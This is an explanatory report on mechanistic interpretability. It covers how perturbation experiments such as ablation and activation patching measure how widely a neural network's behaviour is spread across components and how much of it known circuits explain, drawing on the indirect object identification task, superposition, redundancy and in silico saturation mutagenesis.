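# How widely causes are spread in neural networks, and how much of them known components explain

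## Perturbation experiments and the two questions they raise

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts until the function performs some task well. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect its weights, but reading these numbers does not explain why the network gives one output and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. One of its main methods is the perturbation experiment, in which researchers disturb part of a network, run the network again and measure how much the output changes.

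The results bear on whether a behaviour depends on a few parts or on many that each contribute a little, and on how much of it comes from parts that researchers have already identified. A behaviour can be hard to explain because its causes are spread across many parts or because researchers haven't identified the parts responsible, and these problems need different remedies.

### Components and the residual stream

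Most perturbation experiments on language models concern the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the rest of the computation in a form that much later work adopts. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus all layer outputs so far. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

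Attention layers and MLP blocks alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each token up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons. Researchers can also train a feature dictionary, a set of directions used to rewrite a network's internal values as a few active features, and then treat each feature as a part.

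In this report, a component is any part of a network that an experimenter can disturb separately, such as a weight, a neuron, a head, an MLP block or a learned feature. A component's activation is its value on a given input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour.

Any count of causes depends heavily on the unit chosen. The five models in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. An effect that runs through one MLP block has a single cause if we count blocks, but may have thousands if we count neurons.

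### The indirect object identification task

The most studied test case is a small grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". One simple solution is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

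Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads consistently lower the correct name's logit, which complicates any measure that adds effects together.

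### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means removing its contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. The rest of the network still needs a value from the component, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. $M_A(x, a)$ denotes the output of network $M$ on input $x$ with component $A$ held at the value $a$. Zero ablation sets $a$ to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the component's value on another input. The component's effect is the difference in performance between the ablated network and the intact one.

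These substitutes remove different things. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later layers may depend on a component's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. They used mean ablation instead, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes whatever varies, such as which name it is.

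The choice of ablation can decide whether a component counts as a cause. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The program uses one of its connections only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation of the connection therefore changes nothing, while zero ablation destroys the position information. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit thus depends on the ablation used, even when the full program is known.

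The substitute value can also harm performance itself. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, where the new value carries false information about the input or clashes with the other components in a way that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that harms performance least. On the IOI task, the optimal-ablation effect of the median head or MLP block was 33.0% of its mean-ablation effect, 17.7% of its resample effect and 11.1% of its zero-ablation effect. For a typical component, then, most of the effect measured with the usual methods was harm from the substitute, which is a serious problem when counting how many components have a sizeable effect.

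Activation patching gives the experimenter more control. It replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" shift. This is repeated for each component of interest. Each patch needs its own run of the network, so large surveys often estimate the effects from gradients. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds components that handle the landmark but not those that handle English grammar. If the second prompt were an Italian translation of the first,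 it would instead find components that track the language.

Patching can go in two directions. In noising, the experimenter puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and looks for what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt and looks for what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If an output requires both components A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still wrong. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one leaves it intact. Researchers who patch in only one direction, one component at a time, can therefore miss real causes.

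### Measuring the change in output

An experimenter also has to choose what to measure at the output. Four measures are common.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which the correct answer ranks first | Does not move until an answer changes rank |
| Logit difference | Logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer | Can rise merely because the wrong answer's logit fell |
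| Loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token | Barely moves once the correct answer is far ahead |
| KL divergence | Discrepancy between the intact output distribution $P$ and the perturbed one $Q$: $\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ | Registers every change, relevant to the task or not |

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The residual stream is a sum, and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the others do. In contrast, increasing a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder measure. When many components each contribute a little, it can make all of them look unimportant, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change the answer.

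The choice of measure can therefore change how concentrated an effect appears. One experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, at every token position while the model recalled facts. With the same network and patches, the ratio for how strongly the effect centred on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

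### Dispersal and coverage

Dispersal is how widely an effect is spread across components. Coverage is the share of an effect that a catalogue accounts for. A catalogue is any list of components that researchers propose as the causes of a behaviour, such as a circuit or a set of learned features. Once the experimenter has fixed the units, the ablation and the outcome measure, dispersal depends only on the network, while coverage also depends on what researchers have found so far.

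Neither dispersal nor coverage determines the other. If a behaviour runs entirely through three attention heads and the only catalogue lists MLP neurons, dispersal is very low and coverage is zero. If 10,000 neurons contribute equally to a behaviour and the catalogue names all of them, dispersal is high and coverage is complete. A catalogue of the whole network covers every behaviour and explains none. Poor coverage is therefore not evidence that the causes are numerous, and a long catalogue may have nothing missing. In practice, high dispersal and poor coverage do tend to occur together, because researchers usually catalogue only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, and a large number of small effects will fall below it.

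### Measures of dispersal

Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the effects of ablating each of $n$ components separately. The simplest measure of dispersal is the share of the total that belongs to the $k$ components with the largest effects:

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |e_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i|},$$

where $e_{(1)}$ is the largest effect in absolute size, $e_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. Researchers also use it in reverse, fixing the share and counting the components. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), for example, the count is the fewest original attention heads whose contributions to a learned replacement head exceed 90%. About half of the replacement heads in a small language model needed one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more.

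The participation ratio avoids the choice of $k$. It is the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of the squared effects:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i |e_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

*Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011), a work on diffusion through biological networks, gives three small examples. Five equal effects have a participation ratio of 5, two equal effects and three zeros have a ratio of 2, and the effects 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 have a ratio of about 2.8. The ratio therefore acts as an effective number of components. It uses absolute values because some components, like the IOI heads that lower the correct name's score, have effects of the opposite sign. Without absolute values, two strong components whose effects nearly cancel would have a ratio close to zero.

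*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) gives an index based on entropy. It squares each neuron's contribution and divides by the sum of the squares to get proportions $p_i$. It then divides the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, by its maximum, $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. The index is 0 when only one neuron contributes and 1 when all contribute equally.

Measures that square the effects give little weight to a long tail. If one component has an effect of 1 and a thousand others have an effect of 0.001 each, the large component accounts for half of the total effect, and reaching 90% takes 801 components. But the participation ratio is about 4, and the entropy index is about 0.002. Someone who reads only these two figures would conclude that the causes are few, although half of the total effect lies in the tail. It is therefore safer to report a top-$k$ share alongside the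 participation ratio.

Measured dispersal depends on the quantity put into the formula as well as on the formula itself. In one experiment, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained a small network on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number), then continued training with a rule that evens out the learning signal each neuron receives. The participation ratio of the neurons' outgoing weights, as a fraction of its maximum, rose from 0.60 to 0.99. The same ratio for ablation effects rose from 0.40 to 0.72. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed above 98% throughout, so dispersal rose considerably with little change in behaviour. The weights gave a higher figure than the ablations both before and after the rule was applied.

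All these measures divide up the sum of the components' separate effects, which need not equal the effect of removing all the components together. The difference is the interaction between the components, which ablating them one at a time does not measure.

### Measures of coverage

The usual measure of coverage for a circuit is faithfulness, which records how closely the circuit matches the whole network when the experimenter ablates everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopt a normalised version from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024):

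$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is an outcome measure such as the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit has the same $m$ as the fully ablated network, and 1 means that it has the same $m$ as the full network. Values can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that weaken the behaviour.

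Wang and colleagues compared their IOI circuit with the full network without using the baseline. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, and they reported that it achieved 87% of the performance. Normalising by the baseline can change this figure. If the fully ablated network had kept a logit difference of 1.0 (an invented number), the same circuit would score 82%. The ablation method can change the score much more. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit using mean and resample ablation, ablating either components or connections, at either all token positions or only selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

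A faithfulness score also depends on the size of the circuit, because a larger circuit leaves less to ablate. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute the score for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve is larger when a method finds components that help performance. The area between the curve and the line $f = 1$ measures how far the circuits depart from the full network in either direction, so a smaller area is better.

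High faithfulness does not guarantee that a circuit contains every cause. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to perform the task. A catalogue with just one of them is perfectly faithful and omits half of the mechanism. They therefore added a criterion of completeness: the circuit and the full network should remain similar after the removal of any subset $K$ of the circuit's own components. In symbols, with $F$ for the average logit difference and $M$ for the full network, the incompleteness score

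$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K \subseteq C$. In the example, let $K$ be the listed sub-circuit. Nothing is left of the catalogue, while the full network still performs the task with the other copy, and the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and all the scores were small. Then they built subsets one component at a time to make the score as large as possible, and reached 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original logit difference. So the circuit failed their stricter test, even though it recovered 87% of the network's performance and included backup heads, which take over when the main ones are removed. The subsets with large scores mostly mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left explaining them to future work.

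Later work often uses "completeness" for a different test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) follows earlier papers in removing the entire circuit and measuring how far the remaining network's output departs from normal, on the grounds that a small sample of subsets gives unreliable results. This is close to testing only the case $K = C$. It takes far less computation and would expose the missing sub-circuit in the example above, but it does not test the effect of removing only part of a circuit, so completeness scores from the two tests are not comparable.

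### A comparison with genetics

Geneticists face similar questions about inherited traits. In saturation mutagenesis they induce mutations until they have probably hit every gene that could affect a trait, so that a gene's absence from the results is evidence that it doesn't affect the trait. Saturation perturbation, the counterpart for neural networks, disturbs every element of a chosen set. Even a full screen can miss genes if it changes only one at a time, because other genes may be redundant with the changed gene or compensate for it. *How to understand the cell by breaking it* (Markowetz, 2009), a review of gene perturbation screens, identifies this as an important limitation, which experimenters can overcome only by perturbing several genes at once. The number of combinations grows so quickly that screens at the time mostly stopped at pairs. In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan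 Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model, a hypothesis about how widely the causes of a trait are spread. It holds that gene networks are so interconnected that nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue has some small effect on a complex trait, and that these peripheral genes together account for most of its heritability.

Missing heritability is a problem of coverage. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a population, that genetic differences account for, and researchers have traditionally estimated it by comparing relatives. For human height the estimate is about 80%, but the variants known by 2009 accounted for only around 5%. The 80% is a population estimate that depends on assumptions about shared environments, and nobody can reset one person's genes and measure their height again. Even in cell cultures, as Markowetz notes, geneticists often do not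 know how strongly they have suppressed a gene. Experimenters have more control over a network, because they can observe every weight and activation, set any of them to an exact value, restore it, and rerun the same input. A shortfall in a circuit's coverage is therefore a gap between two direct measurements, and the genetic findings are not evidence about how many causes a network's behaviour has.

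## Theory: why effects spread and why single tests miss causes

The design of a neural network doesn't force a behaviour to depend on only a few components. A network may store information in overlapping directions, contain parts that duplicate one another, or add up many small contributions, and each of these would spread an effect across components. Duplication also hides causes when researchers ablate one component at a time.

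An invented network with 22 components illustrates both problems. Its output is

$$y = \max(A, B) + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{20}.$$

On the input of interest, $A = B = 1$ and each of the twenty minor components equals 0.05, so $y = 2$. Ablating a component sets it to zero. The formula describes the whole mechanism. $A$ and $B$ are backups for each other and together supply half of the output, and the minor components supply the other half.

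### Superposition

A layer's activations form a vector with one dimension per neuron. Many researchers think networks represent each feature of the input, such as "mentions a dog", as a direction in this space. The activation vector is then a sum, $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is its value. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. In superposition, a network stores more features than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap.

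Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks trained on artificial data store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. One network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

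Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with each other, so reading one also picks up the others that overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with three features in a plane, at angles of 120° to each other. Projecting $h$ onto the first direction gives $f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_3$. If only the first feature is active, this reading is correct and the readings for the other two are negative. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the error. But if all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and $h$ is zero, as if no feature were present. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so a network can gain more from the extra storage than it loses to interference.

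When a network has more features than neurons, it can't have a separate neuron for each feature. A typical feature direction involves several neurons, and ablating one neuron removes a small part of many features.

Computation can spread in the same way. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues for a layer that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires only if at least two of them are active. The readout for each pair averages all the neurons connected to both inputs, so each AND depends on many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many ANDs. This proves that suitable weights exist, but we can infer little from it about networks of realistic size, because with a million inputs, the main factor in the formula for the number of neurons is about 25 billion.

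At least one small network has learned such a scheme in training. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The trained network used five to seven neurons for each function, and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 functions. To check that the set of neurons identifies the function, they took the activations that one input produced and placed them on another input's neurons. For every pair they tested, the second input's output was then the largest. Ablating a neuron in this network would therefore damage about 11 functions without fully removing any of them.

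This result depended on an unusual training objective, the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors heavily. The network also shared neurons among functions with other exponents from 2.5 to 8. With the ordinary squared error, the same network computed half of the functions almost perfectly and did not compute the other half. A network with fewer neurons than functions therefore does not necessarily spread its computations out.

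Features can be spread over several neurons even when a network doesn't use superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in two neurons, one each. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features still don't interfere because their directions remain perpendicular. Ablating neurons will then reveal two causes for each feature, although ablating along the feature directions will reveal only one. Neurons can also respond to several features because noise in training created redundant copies. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model, though the next section covers measurements of interference between individual weights. Elhage and colleagues write of their own results that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

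### Redundant parts and small contributions

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects redundancy in networks to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Two children throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at once, and either would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, one rock breaks the bottle a moment before the other would have. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are an example of preemption. They are also an example of self-repair, the partial recovery of a behaviour after an ablation, which a later section examines.

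Mueller argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, partly because researchers can often delete many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. This is fairly weak evidence for overdetermination, since the same would be true if many weights did nothing useful. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add, in which case each has a measurable effect of its own.

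Every head and MLP block in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. Many components can therefore shift a logit slightly in the same direction, and each contribution may fall below a researcher's cut-off.

In the example, ablating $A$ alone changes nothing, because $B$ still equals 1, and ablating $B$ alone changes nothing either. Ablating both has an effect of 1, so their interaction is 1. The 22 separate effects sum to 1, although ablating everything has an effect of 2. A researcher who lists only components with an effect above 0.1 will find no causes. Lowering the cut-off to 0.04 adds the twenty minor components, but any cut-off above zero leaves out $A$ and $B$. The participation ratio of the single effects is $1^2/(20 \times 0.05^2) = 20$, which counts the twenty minor components as equal causes and omits $A$ and $B$.

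A component can also matter inside the network without changing the final output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Each step in a causal chain can depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first, so a test that measures only the final output can miss earlier causes.

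Mueller found a case of this in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the model's output. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that. But a catalogue of every such local dependence would be too long to understand.

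### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* classifies the ways components combine as three kinds of gate. Each gate consists of a receiving component and the components that send to it. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately and the contributions sum.

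The pair $A$ and $B$ in the example forms an OR gate. Replacing $\max(A,B)$ with $\min(A,B)$ turns it into an AND gate, and replacing it with $(A+B)/2$ turns it into an ADDER gate. In all three versions, the output is 2 when the network is intact and 0 when everything is ablated, but the single tests give very different results. "Restoring" $A$ means starting with every component ablated and bringing back only $A$.

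| Gate formed by $A$ and $B$ | Cost of ablating $A$ alone | Gain from restoring $A$ alone | Sum of all 22 single-ablation effects | Participation ratio of those effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.4 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.3 |

Single ablations hide the members of an OR gate and credit each member of an AND gate with the full effect, so they can make the same behaviour look either more or less dispersed. Denoising, which restores components, has the opposite bias. Both methods detect ADDER gates.

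The gates also determine which connections a circuit needs to pass the usual tests. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every connection of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one from each OR gate. In the example, $A$ and the twenty minor components score perfectly because they produce an output of 2 without $B$. Completeness, meaning how much the network loses when the circuit is removed, requires every connection of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one from each AND gate. Removing $A$ and the minor components leaves $B$, which still produces an output of 1, so this test detects that $B$ is missing from the circuit. But if $A$ and $B$ form an AND gate, removing the same 21 components reduces the output to 0. The circuit then passes the completeness test even though it lacks $B$, and $A$ does nothing without $B$. A circuit therefore has to pass both the faithfulness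 and completeness tests.

Search methods differ in which members of an OR gate they miss. A greedy search goes through the connections one at a time and permanently removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a cut-off. In the example, if it tries $A$ first, it removes $A$ because the output doesn't change. Removing $B$ would then change the output by 1, so $B$ stays. If it tries $B$ first, $A$ stays instead. The search then removes all twenty minor components, because each removal changes the output by only 0.05, less than the cut-off of 0.1. The resulting circuit has one component and a faithfulness of 0.5.

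Methods that estimate effects from gradients can miss both members. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* demonstrates this with a tiny transformer in which two attention heads each contribute 1 to a sum $x$, and the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output is 1 if either head is active. When both are active, $x = 2$ and the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero for both heads. This is a saturated response: an output that no longer changes when one of its causes changes, because other causes already hold it in place. (Saturation perturbation is unrelated.)

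The experimenters then looked for gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Next they removed one or two connections into the same component, thirty times per component, and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did considerably more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little. The OR connections into a component nearly always came from heads with the same role, as we would expect of backups, while AND connections tended to come from heads with different roles.

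Searching in both directions also found better circuits. Removing one of these circuits did more damage than removing a circuit with the same number of connections found by noising alone, and in most comparisons the two were about equally faithful.

Redundant structures do seem to exist in GPT-2 small, and standard searches miss parts of them, but the counts of AND, OR and ADDER connections do not reliably show how common they are. The labels assume that the noising and denoising searches should return equal numbers of connections. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will appear only there and be labelled AND. The proportions also vary with the search method. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, while the gradient method and a method that learns which connections to keep both found far fewer OR connections.

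### Shapley values

The example needs a way to divide the output that gives $A$ and $B$ some credit. One option comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average amount by which the output rises when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ components and $v(S)$ is the output when only the components in $S$ are active, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

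$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

$A$ comes before $B$ in half of all orders and raises the output by 1. In the other half, $B$ is already active and $A$ adds nothing, so the Shapley value of $A$ is 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for $B$. Each minor component adds 0.05 whatever the order. Shapley values always sum to the whole output when the fully ablated output is zero, and here they sum to 2. Their participation ratio is $2^2/(2 \times 0.5^2 + 20 \times 0.05^2)$, or about 7.3, compared with 20 from single ablations. $A$ and $B$ together account for half of the total and have the largest scores of the 22 components, whereas single ablations gave them the smallest.

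Shapley values fix the ranking but don't show how the components combine. $A$ and $B$ each have a Shapley value of 0.5 whether they form an OR, an ADDER or an AND gate. A researcher who wants to disable the behaviour therefore can't tell from these values whether ablating $A$ alone would do nothing, halve the pair's contribution or eliminate it.

The other difficulty is computation. Even 22 components have $2^{22}$ subsets, about 4.2 million, so for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, only estimates from a sample of orders are possible. Many of the sampled states also have most of the network ablated, so the substitute values are more likely to cause harm.

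### Minimal circuits

Researchers often prefer a small circuit, on the grounds that it leaves out whatever is unnecessary. "Minimal" can mean several things, however. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish several strengths of the idea. They first fix a criterion for when a circuit counts as faithful, and then define:

- **Local minimality:** the circuit is faithful, and removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
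- **Subset minimality:** the circuit is faithful, and removing any set of its components, of whatever size, makes it unfaithful.
- **Cardinal minimality:** the circuit is faithful, and no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

They illustrate the differences with a toy network that takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its components include $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = x_1$, $v_3 = x_1$ and $v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The network's output is the XOR of all its components, which always equals $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful only if it also outputs $x_2$ on every input.

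The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is faithful, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ are equal and cancel. Removing any one component breaks it, since removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves the other uncancelled, and removing $v_1$ leaves an output of 0. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together, because $v_1$ gives the right answer by itself. The circuit is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal. Ablating components one at a time would suggest that all three are essential, which is the opposite of the error with the OR gate. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, since neither component works alone, but only a one-component circuit such as $\{v_1\}$ is cardinally minimal.

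Greedy searches generally guarantee only the weaker kinds of minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating the search until no single component can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit, and that the number of tests grows with the square of the network's size. A single pass is enough for subset minimality if the faithfulness criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Components that cancel, such as $v_2$ and $v_3$, violate this condition. In language models, heads that lower the correct answer's logit could also violate it.

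Even cardinal minimality need not identify a single circuit. Suppose a circuit in the worked example counts as faithful if its output is at least 1.9. The smallest faithful circuits then contain either $A$ or $B$ and any 18 of the twenty minor components. There are 380 of these circuits, each with 19 components, and each omits one of the two largest causes.

### Whether an explanation is unique

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation of a behaviour. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

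Their first approach began with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, requiring each neuron's activations to be consistent with its assigned gate and with the gates feeding into it. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

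The other approach began with an algorithm. XOR has many equivalent formulas, which reach the answer through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues took two of these formulas and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the formula always had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the neurons. They found 159 perfect matches that were also minimal in how they assigned activations to values, with some for each formula. By this standard, the same network implements two different algorithms.

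As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

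Some of this variety comes from lenient criteria. A circuit only had to give the right answers, not match the network's exact output, and it didn't have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be other circuits with unnecessary connections added. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more for counting causes, because two equally valid circuits can give different counts, and a component that is essential in one may be absent from the other.

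It is less clear how far the result extends to large models, where nobody can list all the circuits. Méloux and colleagues moved towards larger models with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, followed by three hidden layers of 3 neurons each. They searched only the small final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier part has any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. In language models, the evidence comes from repeated searches. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and found that structurally different circuits for the same task were largely interchangeable. A later section discusses such findings and the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, the idea that a network spreads a behaviour densely over many components.

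## Perturbing every element of a small system

Saturation perturbation tests every element of the chosen set, so it can detect small effects that a circuit search with a cut-off would discard. It is practical only when there are few elements or each test takes little compute. Researchers have come closest to it with DNA sequences given to a trained network, a game-playing network of 19 neurons, and a single-layer language model.

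### In silico saturation mutagenesis

Biologists train neural networks to predict the activity of a piece of DNA from its sequence of letters (A, C, G and T). In silico saturation mutagenesis (ISM) changes every letter of a sequence in turn and records how the prediction changes. ISM needs only the trained network, whereas the laboratory version requires synthesising a huge pool of altered DNA and measuring the activity of each variant.

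Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, applied ISM to a network that predicts accessibility, or how open a stretch of DNA is to the proteins that bind there. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction for sequence $x$, and let $x_{i \to b}$ be the same sequence with letter $b$ at position $i$. The effect of that change is

$$\Delta(i,b) = f(x_{i \to b}) - f(x).$$

They gave each position a loss score, the largest decrease any substitution there causes, and a gain score, the largest increase. High loss scores mark the motifs, short patterns in the sequence that particular proteins recognise.

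Each position has three alternative letters, so a sequence of length $L$ needs $3L$ runs of the network, plus one for the original. For 1,000 letters, that makes 3,001 runs. *fastISM* (Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) reduces the computation by saving the intermediate values for the original sequence and recalculating only the ones that change. Networks like Basset begin with convolutional layers, in which each value depends on only a short window of the layer below, so changing one letter affects few values. In the paper's example, changing one letter in the middle of a 1,000-letter sequence alters 19 positions in the first layer's output. After a step that merges neighbouring positions, 7 of 333 positions differ, and after the next such step, 5 of 83. The last few layers depend on every position, so fastISM still has to recalculate those in full.

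This reduces the arithmetic for each mutation from about 271 million operations to 15.5 million. In timed tests, fastISM was 10 to 15 times faster than ordinary ISM on two networks of this type. It was only about twice as fast on BPNet, whose layers combine widely spaced positions, so one changed letter affects a large part of each layer.

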